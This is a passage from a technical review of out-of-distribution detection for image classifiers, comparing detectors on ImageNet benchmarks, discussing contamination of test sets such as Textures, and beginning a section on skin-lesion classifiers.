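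Li and colleagues object that logit-based detectors measure uncertainty about which label is right, which differs from uncertainty about whether any label is right. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a low top probability is reasonable even though the images are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with OOD images, the logit-based AUROC fell to about 0.6. Conversely, images in DTD's "striped" category got confident labels, and the detectors did no better than chance on them. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because contamination may make some of those confident labels correct.

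They also examined the usual remedies. Detection improved slowly as networks grew. With the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had more than 5% error on untrained object classes. Hybrid scores such as ViM did not consistently beat simpler ones. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure on a collection of OOD images, improved detection on most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Bayesian methods have a more basic problem. They track uncertainty about the network's own parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulates even though the number of unfamiliar things in the world does not.

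There has been little direct reply. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) presents its result as complementary. It also finds a gap between what an oracle can extract from the features and what a detector without OOD data achieves, and it supports the result about the covariance. But it traces one dramatic failure to the OOD set of a widely used benchmark, which contained one of the trained classes. Correcting the procedure raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some apparent limits of detection may therefore be due to errors in the test sets.

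The argument also seems to apply much more strongly to new classes from a familiar domain than to images from outside it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers trained on a single domain, where all images come from the same kind of source and share a visual style. A distance score on the features of a separate teacher network wrongly accepted 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images of untrained classes from the same domain. The paper attributes the remaining difficulty to overlap between features, which better-shaped features cannot remove. A mole shown to an ImageNet classifier is closer to the easier case of an image from another domain, while an unfamiliar disease shown to a lesion classifier is closer to the harder case of an untrained class from the same domain.

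## Experiments with classifiers trained on everyday photographs

Many ImageNet studies follow an experiment that Huang and Li designed. They retrained only the last layer of BiT, a 101-layer convolutional network that Google had trained on ImageNet-1K. They then compared detectors' scores for ImageNet photographs with their scores for four OOD sets. Three of the sets have 10,000 pictures each: plants from iNaturalist, natural scenes such as forests and icebergs from SUN, and scenes from the Places database. The fourth is DTD, which they call Textures. They reported AUROC and FPR95 for each set.

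Their own detector, MOS (minimum others score), divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has an extra class called "others", which the network learns to choose for pictures from the other groups. A photograph of a dog should get a low "others" probability in the animal group and a high one in the other seven, while an OOD picture should get a high one in all eight. MOS takes the lowest of the eight probabilities and rejects the image if it is high. Training needs no outside images, because a picture of a dog can serve as an "others" example for the plant group.

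MOS wrongly accepted 9% of the plants, 41% of the SUN scenes, 50% of the Places scenes and 60% of the textures. It did better than every other detector on plants and scenes, but on textures KL matching accepted 50% and a Mahalanobis detector 52%. MSP accepted 83% of the textures. KL matching compares an image's full list of class probabilities with the average list for each class, and rejects images that fit none of them.

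MOS may do worse on textures because it learned its "others" classes only from photographs of objects. A close-up of woven cloth might look enough like an artifact to lower the "others" probability in the artifact group, and one low value is enough for MOS to accept an image. Huang and Li did not test this explanation. They found that MOS beat MSP on three of the four sets even when they assigned classes to groups at random, so part of its advantage seems to come from training with "others" classes rather than from grouping the classes sensibly. Retraining more layers improved the network's accuracy on ImageNet but sometimes made detection worse.

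The Mahalanobis detector had the second-best FPR95 on textures but the lowest AUROC, at 72%. This is possible if the detector clearly separated about half of the textures from photographs and ranked the rest no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues also ran a Mahalanobis detector on BiT, and its AUROC on textures was 97%. They used only the last layer's features, whereas Huang and Li combined several layers. When Wang and colleagues added lower layers, the average AUROC over their four OOD sets fell to 56%. They had removed four DTD categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, but this can hardly explain the gap between the two papers' Mahalanobis results, since MSP's AUROC on textures differed by only about 5 percentage points. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, however, early layers often did better than the last one. The best choice of layers seems to depend on the network,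 and "Mahalanobis" in a table of results can refer to very different detectors.

### How the ranking changes on textures

Wang and colleagues compared nine detectors on BiT. The detectors that use features did far better on textures, with AUROCs of 98.9% for ViM, 97.7% for the residual score and 97.3% for Mahalanobis. KL matching, the best detector that used only the class outputs, reached 86.9%. On iNaturalist's plants, KL matching had the highest AUROC of the nine, at 93.0%, and the residual score had the lowest, at 76.8%.

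They looked for the reason in the residuals, whose average length was 8.16 for textures and between 4.65 and 5.16 for their other three sets, with plants lowest. Even a crude score, based only on the angle between an image's features and the part of the feature space that affects the logits, reached 95.5% on textures.

Wang and colleagues also warned that a test set with a narrow subject is easy to exploit. On textures, the best of the nine detectors scored 10.5 percentage points above the average, compared with 6.1 points on plants and 5.6 on OpenImage-O, their own set of varied web photographs. A large lead on textures may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector handles other inputs.

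*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) tested newer detectors on the same BiT network. Three of them modify the network's last steps and then compute the energy score. ReAct caps unusually high activations, DICE keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most to each class, and ASH-S removes small activations and enlarges the rest. The multi-method ensemble (MME) combines several scores. The table shows AUROC in percent.

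| Detector | Basis of the score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | class outputs | 87.9 | 81.8 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| Energy | class outputs | 84.5 | 87.2 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| KL matching | class outputs | 90.8 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 83.2 |
| DICE | energy with fewer weights | 91.4 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 83.7 |
| ReAct | energy with capped features | 91.5 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
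| ASH-S | energy with pruned features | 93.9 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 97.6 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 85.8 | 78.1 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| ViM | features and class outputs | 89.4 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 98.9 |
| MME | features and class outputs | 95.5 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 98.5 |

The ranking of the nine detectors changes with the test set. Mahalanobis is last on Places and second to last on plants and on SUN, but on textures it is almost level with ASH-S in third place. With the usual threshold, it wrongly accepts 14% of the textures and 82% of the Places scenes. A forest or a street contains the same leaves, walls and sky as the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, so its features probably lie fairly close to some class average. A surface that fills the frame seems to shift the features in directions in which they vary little within any class. Wang and colleagues report that a large share of the pictures in the scene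 sets cannot be told apart from ImageNet images, which makes every detector look worse on those sets.

ViM rises from the middle of the table to first place because it adds the residual to the energy, and the residual is largest for textures. DICE drops from second place on both scene sets to sixth on textures. Its score still depends on the logits, so an image with the few features that matter most to one class still scores high, and a repeating pattern may well have those features. ReAct limits how much a single strong feature can add to a logit, which may be why it does better than DICE on textures. KL matching does much better on plants than on scenes, perhaps because the classifier spreads its probability over an unusual mix of classes when given an unknown plant. The explanations for DICE, ReAct and KL matching are plausible given how the methods work, but the experiments did not test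 them.

MME is the most consistent detector in the table, partly because it classifies each image twice, once by the highest logit and once by the nearest class average, and raises the score if the two labels agree. On BiT, the two labels agreed for 74% of ImageNet photographs, about half of the scenes, 38% of the textures and 32% of the plants. MME combines this check with ViM and other scores. Its average FPR95 over the four sets was 27.6%, compared with 33.2% for ASH-S, the best single detector. ViM did better on textures alone, wrongly accepting 4.6% of them compared with 7.7% for MME.

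Rakotoarivony also proves that multiplying scores together separates ID from OOD images at least as well as the best single score does, where separation is the difference between the average ID score and the average OOD score. Multiplying any score by ten makes this difference ten times larger without changing the order of the images or the AUROC, so the proof doesn't guarantee better detection, and the evidence for the ensemble comes from the experiments.

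### The same detectors on other networks

When Rakotoarivony replaced BiT with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), the ranking changed again. On textures, ASH-S's AUROC fell from 97.6% to 56.8%, and the method wrongly accepted 91% of the images. DICE scored between 62% and 75% on the four sets. Mahalanobis had the best result on iNaturalist, 99.6%, after ranking near the bottom there with BiT. ASH-S probably fails because it removes low feature values, which in a transformer can be negative and may carry useful information. BiT's features come from ReLUs and are never negative, so a low value means a weak response.

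Feature-based detectors also had a smaller advantage on textures with the transformer than with BiT. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the energy score's AUROC on textures rose from 81.1% with BiT to 93.4% with the transformer, while the residual score's fell from 97.7% to 92.2%. ViM and Mahalanobis still beat the energy score, but only narrowly, at 95.3% and 94.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the transformer responds strongly to local patches even in its higher layers. If so, a surface made of familiar patches could produce features much like those of a whole object.

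The transformer did better than BiT on most of the other sets, probably because of its training data. It was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, so some of the iNaturalist plants may have been more familiar to it. Wang and colleagues also tested DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K. With ViM, its average AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 89.2% for ResNet-50d, a convolutional network with the same training set. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear advantage for transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K, although these classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than the ResNet-50 in the comparison (about 81% against 76%).

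Results can also differ between convolutional networks. With RepVGG, ReAct's AUROC was 55% on textures and between 46% and 49% on Wang and colleagues' other three sets, which is slightly worse than chance. The plain energy score reached 75% on the same textures. ReAct is the energy score with capped activations, so the capping must have caused the drop. A detector's good result on textures with one network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well with another, even when both networks learned from the same photographs.

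### Results from OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues tested 19 detectors that need no retraining on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 45,000 ImageNet validation photographs as in-distribution images. They tuned the detectors' settings on separate validation images because some earlier papers had tuned them on the test images, which inflates results. Their main results are averages over the far group (textures, plants and web photographs) and the near group (object classes absent from ImageNet-1K), so they don't show how each detector did on textures alone.

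MSP had an AUROC of 85.2% on the far group and 76.0% on the near group. ViM did better on the far group (92.7%) but worse on the near group (72.1%), as did the nearest-neighbour detector (90.2% and 71.1%). Some detectors did better than MSP on both, led by ASH (95.7% and 78.2%) and ReAct (93.7% and 77.4%). ASH's near-group score was the highest of any detector without retraining. Much of the apparent progress on ImageNet detection has thus been on images that differ plainly from the training photographs, and some methods that improved on those images did worse on unfamiliar objects.

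MOS scored 82.8% on the far group, less than MSP, although it had beaten MSP by a wide margin in its original experiment. The two experiments used different networks, and the retraining may have worked less well this time. MOS lowered the ResNet-50's classification accuracy from 76.2% to 72.8%, whereas Huang and Li had found almost no change in accuracy. Mahalanobis also did poorly, with 74.3% on the far group. Wang and colleagues had obtained an average of 88.3% for it with ResNet-50d on four sets, which included all three types of image in the far group. Differences in training or implementation may explain the gap, but neither paper investigated it.

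Zhang and colleagues also tested a network trained with repainted images, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to make classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape. If reliance on texture were the main reason that classifiers accept OOD images, this training should help. On the far group, MSP's AUROC rose only from 85.2% to 85.7%, while ASH's fell from 95.7% to 94.9%. The change on textures could be larger than these averages, but the results give little reason to expect that a classifier with less texture bias would be much better at rejecting images of surfaces.

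In the full-spectrum test, which also counts altered ImageNet pictures as in-distribution, MSP's AUROC on the far group fell from 85.2% to 72.3%. On the near group, most detectors lost more than 10 percentage points. A detector that responds to unusual appearance will reject a blurred photo of a dog as well as a photo of cloth, and a test on textures alone cannot reveal this. The full-spectrum test seems more relevant to phone pictures of skin, which vary in light and focus.

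Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, for which the far group contains textures, digits and scenes. ASH scored 78.5% on this group, compared with 90.7% for MSP, 93.5% for ViM and 93.0% for the nearest-neighbour detector. Methods that change how a classifier is trained also did better with CIFAR-10 than with ImageNet. One of them, LogitNorm, scored 96.7% without using any OOD images in training.

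They also trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with outlier exposure, using images from 597 other object classes. This raised the AUROC on the near group to 88.3%, from 80.3% with MSP. On the far group, the AUROC was 81.4%, below the 82.4% of the nearest-neighbour detector, which does not use such images. Training on photographs of other objects thus helped most with detecting objects and much less with textures, digits and scenes. This agrees with the earlier example of the "none of these" class, which worked only for images that resembled its training examples.

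### Detectors built on vision-language models

CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. One part of the network turns the picture into a vector, and another part does the same for a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra". CLIP predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector. A picture is then OOD if none of the class names fits it, even though CLIP's training images could well have included similar pictures, such as ones of fabrics, rust and skin.

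Maximum Concept Matching, as *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) describes it, applies softmax to the similarities and uses the highest result as the score. It works like MSP, with class names in place of a trained last layer. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, studied an extended version that adds texts for things outside the list, such as "an unrelated object". With K class texts, M extra texts and $s_i(x)$ for the similarity between image x and text i, the score is

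$$S(x) = \frac{\max_{i \le K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K+M} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}$$

They set the constant τ to 1 and used as many extra texts as class texts. Suppose there are two of each. An ID image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to the class texts and 0.15 to both extra texts, so its score is 0.276. An OOD image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.20 to the class texts and 0.28 and 0.27 to the extra texts, so its score is 0.250. Without the extra texts, the scores would be 0.525 and 0.512, half as far apart. The extra texts therefore help when OOD images match them better than ID images do.

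Textures were harder than iNaturalist's plants for both versions of CLIP in the main comparison. The version with a ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 24% of the plants and 39% of the textures, and the version with a ViT-B/16 transformer wrongly accepted 24% of the plants and 47% of the textures. Textures were the hardest of the four sets for the transformer version, but the ResNet version did worst on Places, where it wrongly accepted 45% of the images. Textures were by far the easiest set for ViM and Mahalanobis on BiT.

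Lee, Cao and colleagues connect the poor result to a two-dimensional map of CLIP's image vectors, in which textures lie close to ImageNet pictures. The map mostly describes the problem rather than explaining it. Because it reduces the vectors from hundreds of dimensions to two, points that are close on the map may also be far apart in the full space.

Another part of their analysis explains this better. They attribute CLIP's advantage over ordinary classifiers to the concepts it learned from captions, and describe DTD as differing mainly in texture rather than in meaning. The class texts name objects, and the extra texts they give as examples mention "an unrelated object" or "a random scene". None of these describes a bare surface, so a striped cloth may match "zebra" better than any of the extra texts. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, combining several layers of a CLIP model helped most with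 textures, which suggests that the final image vector loses some of the surface detail a detector could use.

Lee, Cao and colleagues conclude that CLIP detectors outperform those for ordinary classifiers on every set, but their results on textures don't quite support this. ODIN, a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before scoring it, wrongly accepted 47.0% of the textures with an ordinary ResNet-50, and CLIP's transformer version accepted 47.4%. On plants, CLIP wrongly accepted 24% and ODIN 42%. The comparison also included only detectors that use the class outputs, and left out Mahalanobis and ViM, which were among the best on textures in the BiT experiments.

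Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP did substantially better than an ordinary transformer of the same size on the far group, but had mixed results on the near group. A classifier built on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, beat the ordinary transformer on both groups. Broad training therefore seems to help with unfamiliar images in general, even if CLIP's texts describe surfaces poorly.

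Lee, Cao and colleagues report that the performance of CLIP detectors also depends heavily on the wording of the texts, while ordinary image noise has little effect. This sensitivity to wording makes results less predictable, but it also lets users adapt the detector. Someone who expects pictures of skin could add "a close-up of human skin" to the extra texts without collecting any examples. Whether this would work for dermoscopic images depends on how well CLIP connects such words with magnified lesions.

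### From textures to skin lesions

The benchmarks in this section include no separate set of skin lesions, and their texture results are only an indirect guide. In Rakotoarivony's experiment on BiT, MSP wrongly accepted 77% of the textures and ViM accepted 5%. If magnified moles, like textures, shift the features away from the usual directions, ViM should reject most of them and MSP should accept many. The gap would probably be smaller with a transformer. But ASH-S and ReAct both fell from good results on textures to near chance when the network changed, so these figures can't replace a test on lesions with the network in question.

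For such a test, researchers would set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, run the HAM10000 images through the unchanged classifier, and count how many the detector accepts. Repeating the test with DTD could show whether the detector accepts lesions about as often as other surfaces.

*A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2020) applies models trained on natural images to ISIC lesions, but its benchmark tests transfer rather than rejection. The model adapts to a few labelled lesion images for each diagnosis and is then scored on how accurately it diagnoses new images. An OOD test gives the classifier no lesion labels and counts any accepted lesion image as an error.

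A network can adapt well to diagnosing lesions but be poor at detecting them as out-of-distribution, or the reverse. Suppose its features separate melanomas from common moles, but both lie among the features of ImageNet photographs. The network could then learn the diagnoses from a few examples, but a detector based on the same features would accept most lesions as ordinary photographs. If all lesions instead formed one tight cluster far from the training features, a detector could reject them all, but the network would have trouble telling the diagnoses apart. Accuracy after adaptation therefore does not show whether the original classifier would have recognised lesions as unfamiliar.

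## What inspection of the test images shows

The scores in the last section count every accepted test image as an error, which is fair only if none of the images shows a trained class. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein searched 400 random images from each test set commonly used with ImageNet-1K classifiers for objects from any of the 1,000 classes, including objects in the background. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. About a quarter of the images in Textures (DTD) showed an ImageNet object.

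| Test set | Images with an ImageNet-1K object | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| Textures without four categories | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% |

The middle column comes from the audit, and the last column is calculated from it as explained below. With 400 images per set, the figure for Textures is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The audit did not cover SUN, which probably has a similar problem to Places.

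The rates also depend on the researchers' strict definition, which counts an image as OOD only if no trained class is visible anywhere in it. One of their examples is a photograph of a flying fox, an animal that ImageNet-1K lacks, with oranges in the background. They treat "orange" as a correct answer and a rejection as a mistake, but a user who wants to know about the animal might well prefer the rejection. This objection is strongest for scenes, where the ImageNet object is often a minor detail, and weaker for textures, where the pattern is often on the object itself.

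### How ImageNet objects get into the test sets

Some categories in the source collections are ImageNet classes under another name, which the researchers call categorical contamination. DTD's "honeycombed" category is full of honeycombs, and "honeycomb" is an ImageNet class. Its "bubbly", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled" categories also overlap with the ImageNet classes for bubbles, spider webs and spirals. In Places, "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay".

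Wang and colleagues excluded these four categories from their experiments, which left 5,160 DTD images, but 20.0% of those still show an ImageNet object. At the audited rates, the full set has about 1,440 such images and the reduced set about 1,030, so excluding the four categories removes only slightly more than a quarter of them.

Most of the rest is incidental contamination, where the category itself does not overlap with a trained class but some of its images show one. For example, many of the "striped" images in DTD show zebras, and "zebra" is an ImageNet class. A picture from a "sky" category may include a plane, and a picture of a table knife may include a plate. Comparing lists of names, which is how Huang and Li selected their test sets, cannot reveal these cases.

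### What contamination does to the scores

Let p be the share of test images that show a trained class, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and r the share of the truly OOD images that it accepts. The recorded false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{recorded}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

At the usual threshold, a perfect detector accepts 95% of ordinary ID images and no truly OOD images, so r is 0. If it also accepts 95% of the ID images in Textures, its recorded FPR95 is 0.256 × 0.95, or about 24%. This assumes that those images are as easy to recognise as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

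Under the same assumption, a hidden ID image would score higher than an ordinary ID image half of the time, so the best possible AUROC is 1 − p/2, or 87% for Textures and 79% for SSB-hard. OpenOOD v1.5 classes SSB-hard as near-OOD, so contamination rather than harder images may explain some of the drop from far-OOD to near-OOD scores in that benchmark.

A better classifier can look worse under these conditions because it recognises more of the hidden objects. If two detectors each accept 5% of the truly OOD textures, but one accepts 95% of the hidden ID images and the other only 50%, their recorded false-positive rates are 28% and 17%. The second detector looks much better, although it is no better at rejecting unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects half of the familiar ones.

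*In or Out?* shows this with real images. A vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing in the picture with confidence, and the benchmark credited it with rejecting the image. For the image of a flying fox with oranges, the transformer predicted "orange", while the ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. The benchmark again scored the ResNet-50 as better, although its prediction was wrong.

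Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. On the Places sample, one transformer had nearly equal FPR95s of 59.5% with MSP and 58.3% with the Mahalanobis detector. After the researchers removed the images with ImageNet objects, the rates were 39.9% and 32.0%. Contamination also changes the interpretation of some older results. In Huang and Li's experiment, MOS accepted 50% of the Places images, which is less than a perfect detector would accept according to the arithmetic above, so it must have rejected many pictures that contained ImageNet objects.

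### How recognisable the hidden objects are

The researchers ran their detectors on the Textures sample before and after cleaning. The table gives FPR95 for a vision transformer (ViT-B) and a version of BiT, the convolutional network from the last section. Both were trained on the larger ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | Transformer, all images | Transformer, cleaned | BiT, all images | BiT, cleaned |
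|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.2% | 43.4% | 72.8% | 68.1% |
| Energy | 35.0% | 20.8% | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.2% | 25.3% | 11.2% | 4.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 28.7% | 15.6% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| ViM | 24.0% | 12.2% | 5.5% | 2.1% |

With the transformer, ViM's rate on all images happens to match that of a perfect detector, but ViM still wrongly accepted 12.2% of the cleaned images. With BiT, ViM's rate was 5.5%, far below the supposed minimum of 24%, which is possible only if ViM rejected most of the hidden ID images.

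The published percentages imply that cleaning removed 112 of the 400 images, of which about 99 showed ImageNet objects and 13 were unclear. MSP with the transformer accepted an estimated 92 of those 112 images, ViM with the transformer about 61, and ViM with BiT about 16. The assumption behind the 24% figure is therefore roughly right for MSP with the transformer but badly wrong for ViM with BiT.

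The likely reason is that DTD's makers chose images that a texture fills almost completely. A close-up of a zebra's flank still shows a zebra, but most ImageNet photographs of zebras also show legs, a head and grass. A detector that responds to unusual features may reject the close-up even when the classifier labels it correctly. Wang and colleagues' AUROC of 98.9% for ViM on the reduced texture set is consistent with this explanation, because the AUROC could not exceed 90% if the texture images that show ImageNet classes scored like ordinary photographs.

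ViM with BiT still rejected about 98% of the cleaned texture images, so its success on textures is real. MSP still failed, accepting 43% of the cleaned images with one network and 68% with the other, so contamination cannot explain why confident labels for textures are so common. Contamination in Textures distorts the error rates much more than the order of the detectors in the table, which stays almost the same after cleaning.

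### A test set that people checked image by image

The researchers then built their own test set, NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Its 64 categories include animals, plants, foods and household objects. They chose categories that looked challenging and checked each category's meaning against the ImageNet definitions. They then inspected every image themselves, using a transformer's five most likely labels for each one as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed an image if an object from a trained class was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They argue that software can't do this job, because a program that could reliably find such objects would already have solved the problem the test poses.

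Each category was scored separately and the results were averaged. The best combination was the transformer from the table with the Mahalanobis detector, which accepted 27.5% of the images on average, compared with 51.9% for MSP. On the older test sets, ViM had been the best detector for this transformer. The acceptance rate varied widely between categories. This combination accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it often classified as bagels, but none of the sweet peas.

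Two NINCO categories are more informative about medical images than anything in Textures. They show two species of cyanobacteria, and many of the pictures were probably taken through a microscope. Although these pictures look very unlike everyday photographs, the same ImageNet transformer gave nearly all of them a confident label. MSP therefore accepted 97% of one species and 96% of the other, among its worst results on all 64 categories. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 3% of the first and 61% of the second. The categories contain only 33 and 46 images, so the exact rates are uncertain.

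### Do lesion photographs have the same defect?

A magnified mole does not belong to any ImageNet class, so categorical contamination is not a concern for HAM10000 or ISIC 2019, but incidental contamination is possible. Doctors sometimes place a ruler or a printed scale beside a lesion to record its size, and "ruler" is an ImageNet class. ImageNet-1K also has classes for adhesive bandages and for bubbles, which can form in the fluid that some doctors put between the skin and the lens. Under the strict definition in *In or Out?*, a lesion photograph with a visible ruler is not OOD.

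Tschandl and colleagues manually reviewed HAM10000 and removed images with objects that might identify a patient, but this criterion would not exclude images with rulers. The audit of ImageNet test sets included no medical images, and its rate for Textures does not indicate how often rulers appear next to moles.

Rulers would have little effect on the scores if they are uncommon. If 5% of the lesion images showed one and the classifier recognised rulers as well as it does in ordinary photographs, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 4.8%. The figure would probably be lower, because a few tick marks at the edge of a picture are probably harder to recognise. This much contamination could change the order of two very good detectors, but it could not explain why a poor one accepts half of all lesion images.

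Researchers can check for the problem without inspecting the whole set by listing the lesion images that the detector accepts and reading the classifier's labels for them. If many of the labels are "ruler" or "Band Aid", they should look at those images before counting them as errors. An image of a mole labelled "ruler" still counts as an error if it contains no ruler, and the network may have responded to a stray line or hair.

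Whether an image counts as contamination also depends on the classifier's classes. A DTD photograph of freckles is OOD for an ImageNet classifier, but it may fit a class in a classifier trained on skin conditions. A photograph of a zebra is contamination for the ImageNet classifier but a valid OOD image for the skin-condition classifier. The 25.6% figure therefore applies only to classifiers with ImageNet-1K's classes.

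### Blank images and other synthetic tests

*In or Out?* also includes 17 "unit tests" made of artificial images that any good detector should reject. Some use a single colour, such as black, white or a random shade of grey. Others use coloured stripes, smooth blobs, random noise or the shuffled pixels of a real photograph. Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them. The researchers ran the tests with 26 networks.

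Many detectors failed these tests. With the transformer that did so well on NINCO, ViM accepted 100% of the white images and 46% of the grey ones. ViM and the Mahalanobis detector each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Both accepted every black, white, grey and single-colour image when used with a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K. With the same network, MSP rejected all of these images but accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes.

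The result was the opposite with BiT. ViM and the Mahalanobis detector accepted no artificial images, while MSP failed 11 of the 17 tests. With the transformer from the earlier table, the Mahalanobis detector passed every test and also had the best NINCO score. So a detector can do well on both kinds of image, but whether it does depends on both the method and the network.

The failures may occur because a blank image produces weak or average features. A real photograph usually differs slightly from its class average in hundreds of features at once, and these differences add up to a large distance. A blank image without these differences can be closer to a class average than most real photographs are, so the Mahalanobis detector scores it as very normal. The residual that ViM relies on can be small for the same reason. The researchers did not test this explanation.

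With a small CLIP model, a detector that scored each image by its highest similarity to the class texts failed 15 of the 17 tests. Applying softmax to the same similarities, as Maximum Concept Matching does, reduced the failures to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities, so the artificial images seem to have matched all the class texts to a similar degree.

These failures are evidence against the common belief that the most distant inputs are the easiest to reject. Some of the best detectors accept a blank white image, even though it has less in common with a photograph of a dog than a piece of cloth or a mole does. Detection depends on where the network places the image among its features, which a person can't judge by looking at the picture. OpenOOD's rule assigns labels according to detector performance, so a white image could be near-OOD for one network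 and far-OOD for another.

But the results also look more dramatic than they are, because the 400 white images differ only in size and file format. The white test is effectively a single input, which a detector either accepts or rejects. An error rate of 100% means that the detector makes the same mistake on every image. That mistake can still be serious, because a covered lens or a broken camera produces this kind of picture.

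### Should researchers keep using Textures?

Recent papers still use the full set. With one CLIP model, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reduced the share of textures accepted as ID from 57.3% to 25.5% by combining layers, close to the 24% that a perfect detector would accept. This result is consistent with accepting 95% of the hidden ID images and fewer than 2% of the truly OOD textures, but also with accepting only half of the hidden ID images and about 17% of the OOD textures. Only a cleaned set could show which is right.

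Cleaned test sets have been available since 2023 but are not yet standard. Rakotoarivony (2025) describes its OOD sets as having no classes in common with the training data, although they include Textures and Places. The paper does test on NINCO, but as a near-OOD set alongside SSB-hard, not as a replacement for Textures. Of the 2026 papers discussed earlier, *Decodable but Not Detectable* corrected a contaminated test set in a different benchmark, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* used DTD with plant-disease classifiers, for which the ImageNet objects in DTD's images are mostly harmless.

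There are good reasons to keep Textures. NINCO consists mostly of recognisable things, so it reveals little about how a detector handles a bare surface. Detectors based on features also differ most from those based on class outputs when tested on textures, and these differences remain after cleaning. Dropping the set would make it harder to compare new detectors with many years of published results.

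*In or Out?* provides the 2,715 OOD images left after cleaning samples from eleven older sets, and recommends reporting results on these alongside the originals. The cleaned part of Textures is small, however. One image more or less changes the rate by about a third of a percentage point, so a gap of two or three points between detectors may be due to chance. A more precise test would require inspecting the other 5,240 images in DTD. That is less work than building NINCO, which involved looking through a larger number of pictures to find 5,879 clean ones.

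## Experiments with skin-lesion classifiers

Researchers usually build a skin-lesion classifier by taking a network trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, replacing its last layer with one that has an output for each diagnosis, and continuing training on labelled lesions. Lesion images are then in-distribution (ID), and everyday photographs are out-of-distribution (OOD), even though the network learned its first features from them. Healthy skin is also OOD, because these classifiers usually have classes only for diseases and growths.

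The retrained network can still only output one of its labels. *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images* repeats an example from earlier work in which lesion classifiers label a picture of a dog as skin cancer.

### Six test sets

In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020) found no suitable benchmark for skin cancer classifiers, so they assembled six sets of OOD images. Two are unrelated to skin lesions: 3,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,350 microscope images of colorectal tissue. Two show healthy skin: 723 clinical photographs and 1,565 lesion-free crops from the dermoscopic images of ISIC 2019. The last two sets each have 2,025 lesion images, with a black box over all or part of the lesion.

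Pacheco and colleagues tested four networks trained on ISIC 2019: DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50 and VGGNet-16. The four are about equally good at diagnosis. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, reused them and give balanced accuracies between 81.2% and 82.5%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the separate diagnoses.)

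Besides the Mahalanobis detector, Pacheco and colleagues tested a feature-based detector called Gram-OOD. A layer of a convolutional network produces many feature maps, each of which records where in the image one pattern occurs. The Gram matrix of a layer multiplies every pair of maps together and adds up the results, so each entry is large if two patterns tend to occur in the same places. For each class, the detector stores the lowest value λ and the highest value Λ that each entry g takes on the training images. A new image then gets a deviation for each entry, using the range for the class that the network predicts:

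$$\delta(g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \lambda \le g \le \Lambda \\ (\lambda - g)/|\lambda| & g < \lambda \\ (g - \Lambda)/|\Lambda| & g > \Lambda \end{cases}$$

If a matrix entry ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 in training, a value of 0.6 gives a deviation of 0.2 and a value of 0.1 gives 0.5. The detector totals the deviations in each layer, divides each total by its typical size on held-out lesion images, and adds up the results. It rejects the image if the sum is high. Pacheco and colleagues' version, Gram-OOD*, first rescales the entries to run from 0 to 1, so that all layers use the same scale. Neither version needs OOD images.

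The table gives FPR95 in percent for DenseNet-121, calculated from the published shares of rejected images. The last two columns show results for detectors from later studies.

| OOD set | MSP | Mahalanobis, "unbiased" | Mahalanobis, tuned | Gram-OOD* | Layer selection | HideCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
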